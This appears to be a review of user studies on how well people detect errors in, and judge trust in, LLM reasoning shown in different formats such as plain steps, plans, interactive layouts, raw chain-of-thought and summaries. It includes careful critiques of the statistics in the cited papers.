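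The formats differed more in how well students located the error. Of the 22 students shown plain steps, 21 found the faulty step, compared with 12 of the 21 shown plans. This gap is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004 by Fisher's exact test), and the uneven spread of planted errors can't explain it, because both formats had errors in the same six problems. But with only six problems, one or two awkward errors could have caused most of the misses. None of the 12 students who found the faulty step in a plan classified the error as the researchers had, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps, so the errors in the plans may have been less clear.

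Plain steps and subproblems differed by only one miss in locating errors (one versus two). The subproblem format also included errors in factual questions, which may have been harder or easier to check than arithmetic.

**False alarms.** Lim and colleagues emphasise that the false-alarm rate for subproblems was 2.7 times the rate for plain steps. The counts were 5 of 24 and 2 of 26, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24), as could the difference between plans and plain steps (p ≈ 0.42). The mix of problems differed here too.

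**Preferences.** Plans got only two more votes than plain steps, which is little evidence that students preferred them. Students' answers to more specific questions matched their performance better than the paper's summary suggests. Asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 students chose plain steps, 9 subproblems and 6 plans. For locating errors, 13 chose subproblems, 10 plain steps and 5 plans. But plans came first, with 16 votes to 4 for plain steps, when students were asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning. Students seem to have known that plans were not the best format for finding mistakes, but still felt more confident with them.

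**Trust and checking.** The paper warns that the preferred formats combine high trust with little willingness to check. Plans had the highest score for not checking, but at 2.64 it still lies between "I would probably verify it" and "I am not sure". Plain steps scored 2.44, and students were slightly more willing to rely on them than on plans. Students gave these ratings only for solutions without planted errors, so the ratings can't show whether any format helps people trust good reasoning more than bad.

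No format was clearly better on the questions about structure. When students picked the step that mattered most for the answer, their agreement was low in every format, at 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. 60% of students pointed to a change of approach in plans and 58% did so in plain steps, even though plans should make the shift from planning to calculation obvious and nothing marks a change in plain steps.

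### Changing the layout instead of the reasoning

In an earlier experiment, students were worst at locating errors when solutions were shown as ordinary text. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions each to school arithmetic problems. Some read ordinary text, and the others used one of three interactive layouts: text that appeared one step at a time, lines of simplified computer code, or a diagram linking the quantities. Students located the faulty step 66.1% of the time with ordinary text, 79.3% with step-by-step text, 80.1% with code and 85.2% with the diagram. The three interactive layouts did not differ significantly from one another.

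Students also judged whether each solution was correct, and were right 73.5% of the time with text and 85.6% with the diagram. These scores are less impressive than they look. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so somebody who called everything wrong would have scored 90%. With only one correct solution per person, the experiment also gives little information about false alarms. The results for locating errors are more convincing because they are harder to achieve by guessing. (The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, presumably by mistake, but the separate comparisons with plain text do differ.)

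The two experiments changed different things. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in four ways, while Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem afresh in each format, so the wording and length also varied. Zhou and colleagues' interactive layouts gave each number its own colour and kept a summary of the problem's facts beside the solution. A reader checking Anna's apples could quickly see that Elsa has 5. A plan has no such aid, and it adds text that the reader has to match with the calculations that follow. Both results could therefore be right, because placing each step next to the facts it uses may help readers even if adding more structure to the reasoning itself does not.

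Better layout does not always work, though. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write reasoning specifically for users. Each step stated its goal, assumptions and result, so people could check it without remembering the rest. They could click on a step to see which earlier steps it used, and correct a mistake at the step where it occurred. Eighty people each checked four arithmetic solutions, two right and two wrong, using either this system or ordinary reasoning text.

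| Measure | Rewritten reasoning | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers that the person's feedback corrected | 36% | 60% |

People found the rewritten reasoning easier to use and more useful, but both of their performance scores were lower with it, though not significantly. The evidence for the higher ratings is not very strong either, because Schröppel used a one-sided test for them, which checks only for an improvement. In the two-sided test used for performance, the difference in usefulness would not have been significant (p ≈ 0.09).

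The last row of the table covers only people who correctly recognised at least one mistake, 13 of the 37 with rewritten reasoning and 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning. This difference could also be chance, and the two groups saw different solutions, so the errors may not have been equally easy to spot. Still, nothing here suggests that the rewriting helped people find mistakes. Schröppel thinks the length of the rewritten solutions may be the reason. They were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, since steps that make sense alone have to repeat their context.

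### Raw reasoning and summaries

The solutions in these experiments were much tidier than the text that reasoning models produce while they work on a problem. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed people this kind of raw text from DeepSeek-R1. Participants read five questions about facts from a person's life, each with an answer and some reasoning. Four groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of reasoning: the raw text, a summary of it in under 100 words, an explanation written afterwards, or a short derivation that a simple algorithm assembled from the relevant facts.

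| Average rating (1–5) | Raw text | Summary | Later explanation | Algorithm's derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow at every step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Free of major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The raw text was the hardest to follow and the most demanding. Summaries were much easier, and people who had them reported significantly less effort and frustration than people who had the raw text. The difference in mental demand was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

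These are all ratings, so the study can't show that summaries improve understanding of the model. In the second row of the table, people rated summaries as having fewer gaps than the originals, even though a summary leaves out most of the original's steps. They were probably judging how smoothly the text read, since they couldn't know what the summary had omitted.

Experienced users have similar complaints about raw text. For *When the Chain Breaks*, nine of them read an example with errors and answered an online survey. Several said the text was too long and had no summary. They also described such text as repetitive, with abrupt jumps that made it hard to connect a step with earlier ones. One said that the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier". They asked for shorter text that highlights assumptions and turning points.

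The researchers then built a tool that draws links between steps and marks suspected errors in red. Sixteen people tried it on two examples, one of them 97 steps long, and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The paper doesn't report how many errors they found or compare using the tool with reading plain text. In a separate test, the tool caught about 80% of the real errors, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

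Many people never see a model's raw reasoning. According to the same paper, in March 2026 the chat services of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries of it, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text.

### When readers can't solve the problem themselves

Most adults can solve school arithmetic without help, so they can check a solution by working out the answer themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) instead used problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school and could understand the terms, but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong. Four of the five groups, each with 25 people, saw some kind of reasoning or explanation.

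| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall | Rated helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

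Nobody did much better than guessing, which would score 50%. People rated summaries as helpful more often than raw reasoning, much as in the earlier study by the same research group, but judged slightly fewer answers correctly with summaries. All the differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw raw reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The paper concludes that raw reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right, but these figures don't show that. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument slightly better, because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arguments for and against were the most promising format, since people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though a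 larger study would have to confirm this.

People judged answers less accurately when they found the raw reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. Perhaps bad reasoning both annoyed people and helped them notice that the answer was wrong. If so, a smoother summary could make wrong answers harder to notice.

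### Checking the answer and understanding the model

In the exam experiment, people most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written that argument to defend an answer DeepSeek-R1 had already given. The argument could help people check the answer, but it did not show how DeepSeek-R1 had found it.

In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, people gave the algorithm's derivation 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, the highest score of any format, even though no language model had written it. The derivation was clear and correct, and people took that as insight into a model.

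GPT-5's solutions in the six-format experiment raise a similar problem, because OpenAI doesn't release the model's raw reasoning and the students instead read steps written as part of its answer. For the apple problem, a model could recall the answer 12 and then write 5 + 2 = 7 and 5 + 7 = 12. Students could use those steps to check the answer, even though the steps would misrepresent how the model got it. Lim and colleagues say they studied how people evaluate answers and did not treat the text as a faithful record of the model's reasoning.

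A right answer also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on valid step-by-step solutions to school mathematics. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than the training examples, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. A mistake in the written reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the answer is wrong or, as the paper points out, that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

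*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether people understand how a model works through a problem. Eighteen people read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about three problems, once as raw text and twice in interactive views. The views divided the reasoning into up to four phases, such as a first solution and later checks, which people could open to read the original text. People summarised the model's strategy more accurately with the views than with raw text, and reported less effort.

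The views also displayed a one-sentence summary of each phase, written by another language model, so people asked to summarise the strategy could take much of their answer from the screen. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy described in the text may differ from what the model did. Levy and colleagues found that readers do little better than chance at telling which sentences influenced the model's next one. Asking people to predict what the model would do on altered versions of the problems would be a stronger test.
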